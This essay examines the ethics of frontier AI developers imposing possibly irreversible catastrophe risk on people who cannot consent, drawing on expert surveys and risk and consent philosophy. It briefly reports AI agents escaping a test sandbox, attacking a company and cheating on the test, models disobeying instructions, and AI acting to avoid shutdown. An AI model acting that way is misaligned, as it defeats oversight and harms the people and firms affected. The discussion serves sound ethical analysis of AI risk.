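# Imposing irreversible AI risks on future people who cannot consent

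## What risk does frontier AI development impose, and on whom?

The ethics of risk imposition asks when one person may expose another to a chance of harm they did not choose. A driver who speeds past a school imposes such a risk, and so does a landlord who leaves a faulty boiler in place. In most familiar cases, the harm strikes a few people, and others survive to pay compensation, punish or rebuild. Artificial intelligence has created a far larger risk. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say their work could kill everyone or permanently end human control of human affairs. Future people would live with the result or never exist, and nobody can ask for their consent.

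Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general system can write software, do mathematics and carry out tasks on the internet, while older AI programs each did a single job. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers. The field is aiming for superintelligence, AI far smarter than any human, according to Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building it. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he said that "we don't know how to do that safely."

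Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, sets out three claims behind the fear of an AI takeover. The first is that a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world, since evolution is unlikely to have reached the ceiling of intelligence and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. The second, which he admits is much more open to debate, is that developers could build such a machine fairly soon. The third is that the machine may put other goals ahead of human ones unless its makers align it, meaning they give it goals that fit ours. Almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources, so the worry does not depend on anyone building a malicious system. How soon such a machine could arrive depends partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better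 AI systems, which then do the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that AI companies are starting to pursue this, and that no clear framework exists even for thinking about where it would lead.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the investigators, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test worked and cheat on it. TVW also mentions reports of frontier models that disobeyed instructions during tests and in some cases hacked into real companies.

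### Three outcomes

Extinction is the plainest of the possible disasters. Everyone alive dies, and the generations that would have followed never exist.

People could also survive in permanently worse conditions. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or AI systems might hold power that no later generation could take back. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a similar danger, a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After a loss of control, people might still have food, medicine and long lives but no say in anything that matters. How bad that is depends on how much one values self-government.

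Society can recover from some disasters, such as an AI-designed virus that kills two million people or a cyberattack that wrecks a country's banks. The deaths are permanent, but someone born a century later may know of the disaster only from school.

"Permanent catastrophe" means extinction, or any collapse or loss of human control from which later people cannot recover. Setbacks from which they can recover do not count, however large. A loss is irreversible if later people could not undo it even with all the effort and resources available to them. By this definition, a ruined civilisation that takes three hundred years to rebuild has suffered a reversible loss, even though ten or twelve generations would live and die in the ruins, possibly with no way of knowing whether recovery was coming.

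Philosophers more often speak of existential risk, a term that owes much to Nick Bostrom. Augustine Akah reviews Bostrom's scheme in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2022). Bostrom separates "bangs", in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct fairly suddenly, from "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into what he calls post-humanity. He adds "shrieks", in which post-humanity arrives in a very narrow form, and "whimpers", in which a post-human civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what people value. Much of this scheme measures loss against a future in which humans become something greater, which permanent catastrophe, as used here, does not. If humanity stayed much as it is and remained free to run its own affairs, Bostrom's scheme would class that as a crunch, but it would not count as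 a permanent catastrophe here.

### Who imposes the risk, and who bears it

Developers impose the risk most directly, because they decide what to train and when to release it. They cannot easily claim to be unaware of the risk, since Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Investors also contribute, because no company could train a system of this size without their money. Governments permit the work, and some race one another to advance it. According to TVW, President Trump has stressed the importance of beating China, signed orders limiting regulation by the American states, and chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies check frontier models before release.

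Each of these parties can point to another to excuse its own part in the risk. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, fears that a company will hesitate to slow down because a rival would carry on. If that is right, one firm's restraint might change the total risk very little, and a careful firm in the lead could even lower it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem and says they could stop on their own, SMARTmania reports. Even if Coxon is right, the excuse has a limit, because someone who joins a street race adds to the danger on the road whatever the other drivers would have done without him.

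The people who make decisions about frontier AI development are a tiny fraction of those exposed to its risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks. They assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers do share some of the risk, since an AI that killed everyone would kill them too.

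Häggström's opening example has the same feature. A taxi driver, annoyed by a rising bridge, asks a passenger travelling with two close relatives whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. A sane passenger would say no. Writing in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who faces unknown odds, puts eight billion people at risk rather than four, and does not ask first. The possible benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes saved, but Häggström concludes that Altman has the stronger duty of restraint.

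Adults alive today could lose the rest of their lives. They have some influence, because they can vote, protest, or refuse to work for AI companies, and many would live to enjoy whatever good the technology brings. Children alive today have more years to lose and cannot vote. Future people have no influence, and how AI affects them depends on the outcome. If humanity goes extinct, they will never exist. If there is a collapse or a permanent loss of control, they are the main victims, because they and their children spend their whole lives under it. If there is a setback that earlier people repair, they may lose nothing.

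### How likely do informed people think it is?

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after it removed those invited by mistake. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the English wording from the 2023 round). The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% a year earlier. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least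 a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is a fair comment on the spread, but it doesn't make the low end reassuring. Three quarters of the researchers gave at least 1%, which is the chance of a crash in Häggström's taxi.

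The same researchers estimate a 50% chance that by 2042 there will be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. A child born in 2026 will be about sixteen then.

Risk estimates from people who work or have worked in the laboratories tend to be higher. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning. His estimate is his own, not the company's, and he considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) includes further estimates from Irving and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, and SMARTmania has one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who calls his own figure absurdly high.

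Other polls use different measures. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, whose replies are summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, on a much smaller kind of disaster. The MIT study also uses a threshold well below permanent catastrophe, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

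| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% | Financial Express |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | At least 10% | SMARTmania |
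| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None stated | About 50% | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Williams, September 2026 | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly | *Will AI kill us all* |
| 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or comparable permanent, severe loss of human control | Before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some would not estimate | Omni |
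| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030, on current trends | Over 10% for each of 18 risks out of 24 | GlobeNewswire |
| Forecasting panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute |

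Public debate conflates the estimates in these rows. Scher told TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it", but the researchers were estimating extinction and severe disempowerment together. NDTV reported the MIT result as a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm, although the study's researchers had warned against combining its figures because the categories overlap. A $100 billion loss is also recoverable, so the last two rows give almost no information about permanent catastrophe.

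Even the estimates that do address this risk deserve little trust as measurements. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their main weakness is that experts have no track record on this kind of prediction, so nobody can check whether events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*.

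The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave 2042 for machines that outdo people at every task but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, a gap that AI Impacts' own researchers cannot fully explain. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

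The choice of respondents also affects the estimates. Frontier companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list of researchers, so the sample probably includes too few of their staff. Selection can also favour people already interested in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject, surveyed before the talk began. The researchers' mean was 16.2% on the 2023 question, which the event survey altered slightly. The organisers of the interviews with laboratory insiders, including Irving and Nanda, found participants through their own contacts, and safety staff were over-represented. Some estimates also assume that governments will intervene, while others, like Williams's, assume that they will not. A low estimate that assumes intervention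 would be a poor argument against intervening.

Other experts are more sceptical. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that the extinction forecasts lack the detail this requires. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the popular scenario of an engineered pathogen, because making one that works depends on sequence, temperature and order, and most attempts would fail. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, regards centralised control of AI as the greater danger. Xing's objection weakens the case for one route to disaster. Khlaaf's shows that the percentages are judgements, but it gives no reason to put the probability near zero. An ethical argument about frontier AI therefore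 has to hold across a wide range of probabilities, from about 1% upwards.

### Adding up expected value, and an invented choice

One way to judge a risk is by its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Häggström considers an AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll is 8,000, or 10 billion if the calculation instead uses the 10 million billion people who, by one of Bostrom's estimates, might yet live on Earth. Häggström gives such calculations serious weight but does not treat them as decisive, because with Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, even a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup> gives trillions of expected deaths, and a person who took that literally could never do something as ordinary as cross a street.

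The same arithmetic can also favour taking a high chance of killing everyone, if the good outcome is good enough. Non-consequentialism is the family of views on which an act can be wrong even if its expected results are best. The usual illustration is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think this would be wrong even though it would save more lives, because the one patient has an objection that the benefit to the five does not answer. Non-consequentialists look for such objections by asking who stands to lose, how much, for whose benefit, and whether the person losing out had any choice. They call one person's own objection to an act a complaint, and measure it by what that person stands to lose. Probabilities still matter on most of these views, but each person's loss is considered separately, not only as part of a total.

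Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer could either launch a very advanced AI now with a transition risk of 20%, or pause and launch it in ten years at 10%. Transition risk is the one-off chance that the arrival of such AI causes a permanent catastrophe, and pausing means deliberately delaying the system. The 20% is close to the mean in the AI Impacts survey, but the survey is not evidence for it, and nobody knows whether ten years of work would halve the danger. Transition risk covers the whole arrival of advanced AI because the risks of separate releases add up. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Häggström discusses, has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction to get AI. If companies accepted that risk for each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

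If the catastrophe in the example is extinction and eight billion people are alive, the expected death toll is 1.6 billion from launching now and 0.8 billion from waiting ten years. Someone who adds up expected value would also count the people whom a successful AI might have saved but who die during the wait, the lost prosperity, and the value of future generations. A non-consequentialist would ask what objection a seventy-five-year-old who will not live another ten years has to waiting. The six-year-old has an objection to launching now, and perhaps so does a woman who will be born in 2090.

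Her case runs into the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Who comes to exist depends on which people have children together and when. A choice this large would change jobs, meetings and marriages everywhere, so within a few generations an early launch would probably lead to an entirely different set of people than a pause would. Suppose the early launch goes wrong, and the woman's life in a permanently damaged world is hard but still worth living. She cannot say that a pause would have been better for her, because she would never have been born. If an act wrongs a person only when it makes that person worse off, it is hard to see how the launch wronged her.

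Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. A workable assumption is that people who will exist, whoever they turn out to be, can object to the condition in which earlier people leave the world. The woman could then object that others knowingly left her less than they owed to anyone who came after them, without comparing her life to another she might have had. This assumption is substantial, and by itself it does not cover people who never exist because of extinction. Anyone who rejects it still has to justify the risk to the adults and children now alive, who exist whatever the developer chooses.

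## When is it wrong to expose another person to a risk?

Most philosophical work on the ethics of risk concerns people who are alive at the same time, and the problem is hard even there. Suppose a driver goes down a residential street at twice the speed limit and passes within a metre of a six-year-old who is looking the other way. If the car had hit her, everyone would agree that the driver had wronged her. It missed, so all he did to her was raise, for a second or two, the chance that she would die. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small such a chance must be before imposing it no longer violates the other person's rights. According to the 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), none of the usual moral theories has a satisfactory answer.

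### A right against all risk

A strict answer is that it is always wrong to expose another person to a risk, however small. On this view, if a child has a right that a driver not kill her, she also has a right that he do nothing to make her death more likely. That forbids careful driving as well as speeding, since even a careful driver adds a little danger to every street he uses. It also forbids running a train, lighting a gas stove in a block of flats and going to work with a bad cold. This is the problem of paralysis. Stating the view in terms of duties instead of rights doesn't help, because a duty never to increase anyone's risk of death forbids the same acts.

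A strict rule against exposing others to risk is unworkable even if it makes an exception for consent. If drivers needed permission from everyone they endangered, any resident of a town could stop all the others from driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "a society of stalemates". Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that the strict rule is unfair even to the people it protects. Everyone both bears and imposes risks, so a rule that always favored the person at risk would restrict everyone's freedom in order to prevent harms that mostly never happen.

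### Adding up costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis compares acts by their expected value, usually measured in money. It avoids paralysis by allowing risky acts whose benefits exceed their dangers, such as driving. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, describe the legal scholar Cass Sunstein as one of the method's most influential defenders. He argues that it corrects mistakes people make when they judge risks by instinct, such as overlooking some of the costs.

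Judging risks by total expected harm ignores who bears them. Suppose a government must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimizing the total means putting one person in grave danger to spare a hundred others a small risk. The total also gives no extra weight to avoiding disasters. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty people has half the expected deaths of a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one, so anyone who thinks a society may reasonably prefer the second risk must reject total expected harm as the standard.

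Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if forbidden by principles no one could reasonably reject, starts from the individual instead. According to Erman and Möller, a risk to one person must be acceptable to that person, and the greater good cannot override her objection. But taken strictly, this could again lead to paralysis by ruling out ordinary acts that carry some risk. A pedestrian killed by a careful driver has a very strong objection to careful driving, and contractualists disagree about whether to judge her objection by her prospects before the accident or by what happened to her.

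### Ways to soften the right

One obvious compromise is to set a threshold of risk below which exposure violates nobody's rights. The permitted probability could fall as the harm gets worse, so that the threshold limits expected harm, meaning probability multiplied by severity. Nozick recognized that this threshold would have to be very low. In the natural-rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold can be no higher than a penny's worth of expected harm. If a life is valued at $10 million, purely for illustration, a one-in-a-billion chance of death already reaches that limit, and careful driving would again be prohibited. Many people could also each stay below the threshold and together create a serious danger for which none of them is clearly responsible.

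The exact threshold for acceptable risk matters more for driving than for frontier AI. A threshold that allowed a 1% chance of killing someone would also permit playing Russian roulette on a stranger with a hundred-chamber revolver.

Steigleder describes another approach, taken by Judith Thomson and David McCarthy. Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it. Someone who breaks down a stranger's door to reach a dying man infringes the owner's property right, but does not violate it because he has good enough reason. She tentatively considered, and criticised, the "risk thesis", that people have a right against having any risk imposed on them. McCarthy accepted it, arguing that it has no absurd consequences so long as the right is not absolute. On this view, the careful driver infringes the child's right very slightly, for reasons that outweigh it, while the speeding driver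 has no such reason.

Sven Ove Hansson argues that each person has a prima facie right, meaning one that holds unless something outweighs it, not to be exposed to risks of harm through other people's actions. He calls the problem of explaining when this right gives way the exemption problem. Part of his answer is a fair exchange of risks, in which exposure is acceptable within an equitable system that benefits the person exposed. Hansson also wants to judge the act itself, not only the probability and severity of harm. Dropping a brick off a tall building without looking differs morally from aiming it at someone, and who gains from a risk matters as well as how large it is.

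The weakness of both proposals is that they let good enough reasons override a right without specifying which reasons are good enough. They do put the burden of justification on the person imposing the risk, so the driver has to justify endangering the child, and she doesn't have to prove he was wrong to do it.

Compensation might justify exposing someone to a risk. Nozick considered paying either everyone a risky act endangers or only those it ends up harming. Nobody can compensate the dead, so for lethal risks he thought the next best option might be to pay everyone at risk, though working out all the payments would be enormously expensive. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* defends McCarthy's related idea that existing compensation practices rest on a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose.

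After extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. Only people now alive could be compensated beforehand. If a firm valued each life at just $100,000 and imposed a 20% chance of death on eight billion people, it would owe $160 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

Steigleder's own solution is that people may generally impose risks of mild harms that seldom happen, and of losses they can make good. For example, someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she can buy a new copy, but not if it is a first edition with a personal dedication. People may also impose serious risks that they can control, which is how he defends careful driving. He considers all other risks wrong unless the people affected agree to them, more urgent rights take priority, or the risk belongs to a practice that prevents greater risks and leaves each person's rights better protected.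 His account of driving is open to doubt, as he admits, because even careful drivers sometimes kill people. But it explains why people accept ordinary traffic and condemn a driver who closes his eyes for ten seconds on an empty road.

### Did the driver wrong the child if the car missed?

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, opens by asking how we should judge a driver who risks hitting a child but doesn't. According to Steigleder, her answer is that the child has already suffered a "risk-harm", which is separate from the "outcome-harm" of being hit. Steigleder finds this plausible in some cases. If an airline lets a plane take off with a defect that could stop an engine, it raises every passenger's chance of dying, and it makes sense to call that a harm even if the plane lands safely.

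Stephen Perry disagrees because he thinks talk about risk mostly reflects what people don't know. Suppose a factory toxin gives a severe lung disease to the 25% of exposed men who have a bodily trait that lets it act. No single worker then has a 25% chance of illness. Each either has the trait or lacks it, and those who lack it have lost nothing. By the same reasoning, the car's path and the child's position had already settled that it would miss her. Perry later qualified this view because some exposures change the body in ways that make later illness more likely.

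Lawyers have often taken a similar view. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Ronen Perry (2023) note that courts and scholars often treat actual harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law under which victims sue for injuries. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime when "risk" means only how often harm occurs in some group.

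But someone can wrong a person without harming her. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines Beth driving home drunk and narrowly missing Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth wrongs Adam on several plausible accounts, whether or not she also harms him. Stephen Perry takes a similar view, arguing that people's interest in not being harmed is weighty enough to give them a further interest in not being put at risk, and that rights can protect this further interest.

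John Oberdiek agrees that risk is not harm, but argues that imposing it can be wrong because it reduces a person's autonomy. If someone hides traps around a walker, some of the walker's paths are no longer safe to take, even if he never finds out. The speeding car likewise made stepping off the kerb a fatal choice. Steigleder objects that workmen who dig up a pavement also close off paths, and nobody has a complaint if they fence the holes and leave a safe way round. The danger matters more than the lost options, and the worker who is immune to the toxin has lost no options.

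Steigleder's argument for a right against risk is stronger. Smith picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones was never in danger, but Smith still acted wrongly because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded. Smith's act is wrong even if everything Perry says about hidden facts is true. If only results counted, it would be right to send a heavy lorry over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapse, as long as the lorry got across.

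If only completed harm could wrong people, a developer who gambled with everyone's lives by launching an AI would never face anyone with a complaint about the gamble. If the launch killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain, and if it went well, nobody would have been harmed. Erman and Möller summarise Rahul Kumar's argument that exposing future people to a risk can wrong them even if the harm never occurs. In his example, taken from Parfit, a community picks an energy policy that raises its standard of living for a century but could release deadly radiation several centuries later. Kumar argues that the community wrongs those later people, just as people wrong their contemporaries by endangering them for small gains.

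### What the person imposing the risk could foresee

Smith is to blame because he could have known that the gun might be loaded. In *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, Ekeli (2004) writes that people are responsible for harm, or a risk of harm, only if they could have foreseen it. Someone who knows of a serious, unjustified risk and goes ahead is reckless, while someone who doesn't know but could and should have known is negligent. Ekeli writes that driving too fast near a school is reckless, and often blameworthy whether or not the car hits anyone.

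Ignorance excuses people only when they could not have known what might go wrong. They can foresee a disaster without being able to estimate its probability reliably, so lacking a reliable probability is no excuse. Distance in time is no excuse either. If a company stores nuclear waste carelessly, Ekeli thinks it makes no moral difference whether the leak comes in ten years or in several thousand. Nobody today can say what technology the people of 2200 will have or what they will want, but they will almost certainly need food, water, air, shelter and sleep. Ekeli therefore proposes that if "scientifically based harm scenarios" indicate that an activity threatens future people's ability to meet their bodily needs, those responsible should stop it, make it safer or set aside resources to deal with the danger. Strong competing reasons, such as the bodily needs of people now alive, can outweigh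 this rule.

Developers whose leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction can't plead ignorance. It is harder to say whether their fears amount to a scientifically based scenario. Ekeli wants risk assessments that other people can examine and criticise, and Khlaaf complains that the extinction forecasts lack the detail for that. Parts of the scenario do pass, since investigators could examine what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack, but the step from there to a permanent takeover still rests on argument. Ekeli's rule covers a collapse in which later generations go hungry, but not a loss of control that leaves people well fed, because he doubts that much is predictable about future people beyond their bodily needs. That seems too cautious a basis for judging what a ruined future would lack, because people are unlikely to stop wanting some say in their own lives.

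Experts also disagree about the danger, and Ekeli finds problems with every way of handling that disagreement. Waiting for agreement may leave it too late to act, which is especially serious if the damage is irreversible. Acting on the worst prediction lets the most pessimistic forecaster set policy. A forum of scientists and affected people would be fairer, but someone would have to speak for the unborn. Aviation is a partial guide, because when engineers disagree about whether an engine is faulty, grounding a sound plane is a much smaller mistake than flying a broken one. The precautionary principle in European law is based on similar reasoning and lets governments act on a reasonable scientific suspicion of danger before it is proved.

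### A large, avoidable, poorly measured risk to everyone

Suppose again that a developer can launch now at a 20% transition risk or wait ten years and launch at 10%. The developer cannot appeal to the problem of paralysis, because forbidding the early launch would leave people free to drive, cook and go to work. Each of the eight billion people exposed faces the full 20%, because extinction is a dependent risk, one that strikes either everyone exposed or no one. On Steigleder's test, the launch is wrong without a special justification, since the developer cannot reliably control the risk or repair the damage. The developer also could not claim the freedom that protects careful drivers. Nozick thought that a society that bars an epileptic from driving may owe him something, because driving is part of ordinary life, but that it owes nothing to a manufacturer barred from using an especially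 dangerous process.

Because the developer could wait, it has to justify both building the system at all and the extra ten percentage points of risk. The best reason not to wait is probably the objection of people like the seventy-five-year-old, who would die during the delay. Steigleder thinks a very good chance of saving lives might justify imposing a smaller risk on others, but only in an emergency and only when the harm very probably won't happen. A one-in-five chance that everyone dies is much too high to meet that last condition.

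The poor quality of the estimates doesn't weaken the objection, because Smith didn't know his odds either. Poor estimates do affect the case for waiting, since nobody has measured the dangers of delay any better. Steigleder would rather take too much precaution than too little against a catastrophic risk, unless the precautions carry catastrophic risks of their own. A developer who says that pausing would hand the lead to a reckless rival is relying on that exception, and would have to show that such a rival is likely and dangerous enough to make launching now safer for the people at risk.

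## Does it matter that future people cannot consent?

A surgeon who cuts open a stranger without asking commits a serious assault, but the same cut is treatment if the patient has agreed. Similarly, in the hypothetical choice between launching early and waiting ten years, the developer could defend an early launch much more easily if everyone at risk had agreed to it. Even Steigleder, who rejects most risks that nobody can control or repair, makes an exception when the people affected agree.

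Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, describes consent as a way of allowing someone to do what would otherwise be impermissible. People have claims against one another, such as a claim not to be cut, robbed or endangered, and consent waives a claim for a particular person and purpose. A boxer who steps into the ring lets only his opponent punch him, and only until the bell. Without consent, the claim stands. A builder who cannot reach the owner of a wall does not have permission to knock it down, however hard he tried to find her.

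Consent also has to come before the act. Gunderson borrows Tziporah Kasachkoff's point that a theft is still a theft if the owner later approves of it. Later approval is more like forgiveness. If it counted as consent, a claim would protect nobody, because anyone could ignore it and hope for approval afterward. Later approval would be especially misleading for frontier AI. If a launch caused extinction, nobody would be left to disapprove, so a survey in 2100 could only include people in a world where humanity had survived.

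### Can people have a claim that they cannot waive?

Gunderson thinks appealing to the consent of future people is confused. Writing about genetic changes that descendants would inherit, he argues that someone who doesn't exist can neither consent nor fail to consent now. He adds that a right partly defined by consent covers only those who can give it. Doctors may treat a small child who cannot agree, so people have no general right against being treated. By the same reasoning, future people would have no right against being put at risk without their consent.

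The argument is plausible for medical treatment, where the right is to make decisions about one's own care, but much less plausible for a claim not to be killed or maimed. A two-month-old baby cannot consent to anything, yet her claim not to be thrown out of a window is as strong as an adult's. Her inability to waive it only means that nobody can use her permission as a defence. The same is true of future people if, as assumed earlier, whoever comes to exist can object to the condition earlier people left the world in.

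Gunderson is right that a lack of consent does not by itself make an act wrong. He cites Søren Holm, who notes that consent would be missing even when later generations benefit. If a lack of consent were enough to make an act wrong, parents could not use a genetic treatment to spare a child Tay-Sachs disease, a devastating inherited illness. Consent matters when an act threatens someone with serious harm and so needs an excuse. A developer who cannot get consent for such an act needs a different excuse.

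### A veto for everyone

In medicine, each patient must know the relevant facts and can refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how this doctrine of informed consent replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, calls the voluntary consent of a research subject "absolutely essential". To meet this standard, an AI company would have to explain the danger to eight billion people and stop if one of them refused. Even explaining the danger would be difficult, since experts disagree about whether it is nearer 1% or 50%.

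A general veto would bring back the stalemates that a strict right against risk creates. For example, it would block a necessary factory whose emissions might disturb the neighbours, a case from the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*. This objection is weaker against a veto only on acts that could kill everyone, since such a veto would leave almost all industry alone. But one person could still block the launch out of spite or misunderstanding, and the seventy-five-year-old and many others would die during the delay. Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even he calls "a bit much".

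However many living people had a veto, future people could not use one.

### Hansson's objection and Häggström's reply

In 2006, Sven Ove Hansson argued that attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering, land-use planning and business had failed. A doctor can ask an identifiable patient for consent, but the planner of a large project often cannot say exactly whom it will affect. Informed consent also gives each person a veto, which is unrealistic for such projects. Hansson argued that a weaker arrangement would not be informed consent because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

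Hansson's most important objection is that consent limits the public to accepting or refusing a proposal that others have drawn up. He thinks people should take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. Both options in the invented choice end with a launch. A public that had helped set the options might have rejected both and asked for narrower systems that diagnose cancer or design better batteries.

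A permanent catastrophe would affect everyone now alive, but nobody can identify the future people it would affect. Hansson allows that informed consent may work between a company and its individual customers or employees. An engineer who joins a frontier laboratory knowing the danger might therefore accept the risk to herself. But someone who uses a chatbot to write a cover letter has at most accepted the ordinary risks of using it, and hasn't agreed to the development of its successors.

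Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense is a poor fit for large projects, but says AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large", partly because even a successful launch would disrupt every sector of the labour market and transform society. He wants well-informed voters and elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns, and in 2025 he saw neither. In his later essay he suggests that companies should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

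Häggström's essay criticises Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for not mentioning consent. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. This comparison makes the omission worse, because a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is clearly a good idea.

### What living people say

Nobody has held the kind of vote Häggström wants, so polls are the best evidence of how living people might vote. One of the most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" means systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expect enormous benefits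 while critics warn of extreme risks.

Of those surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. They included 30% who said nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Another 16% were content with normal business development or wanted it as fast as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous. Two-thirds of respondents also thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 58% said the same of ending disease, ageing and death.

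Häggström wants informed voters, so it matters how opinion varies with knowledge. Among people who scored highest on a test about what AI can already do, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. The test partly explains the gap, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and people who know this have more reason to worry.

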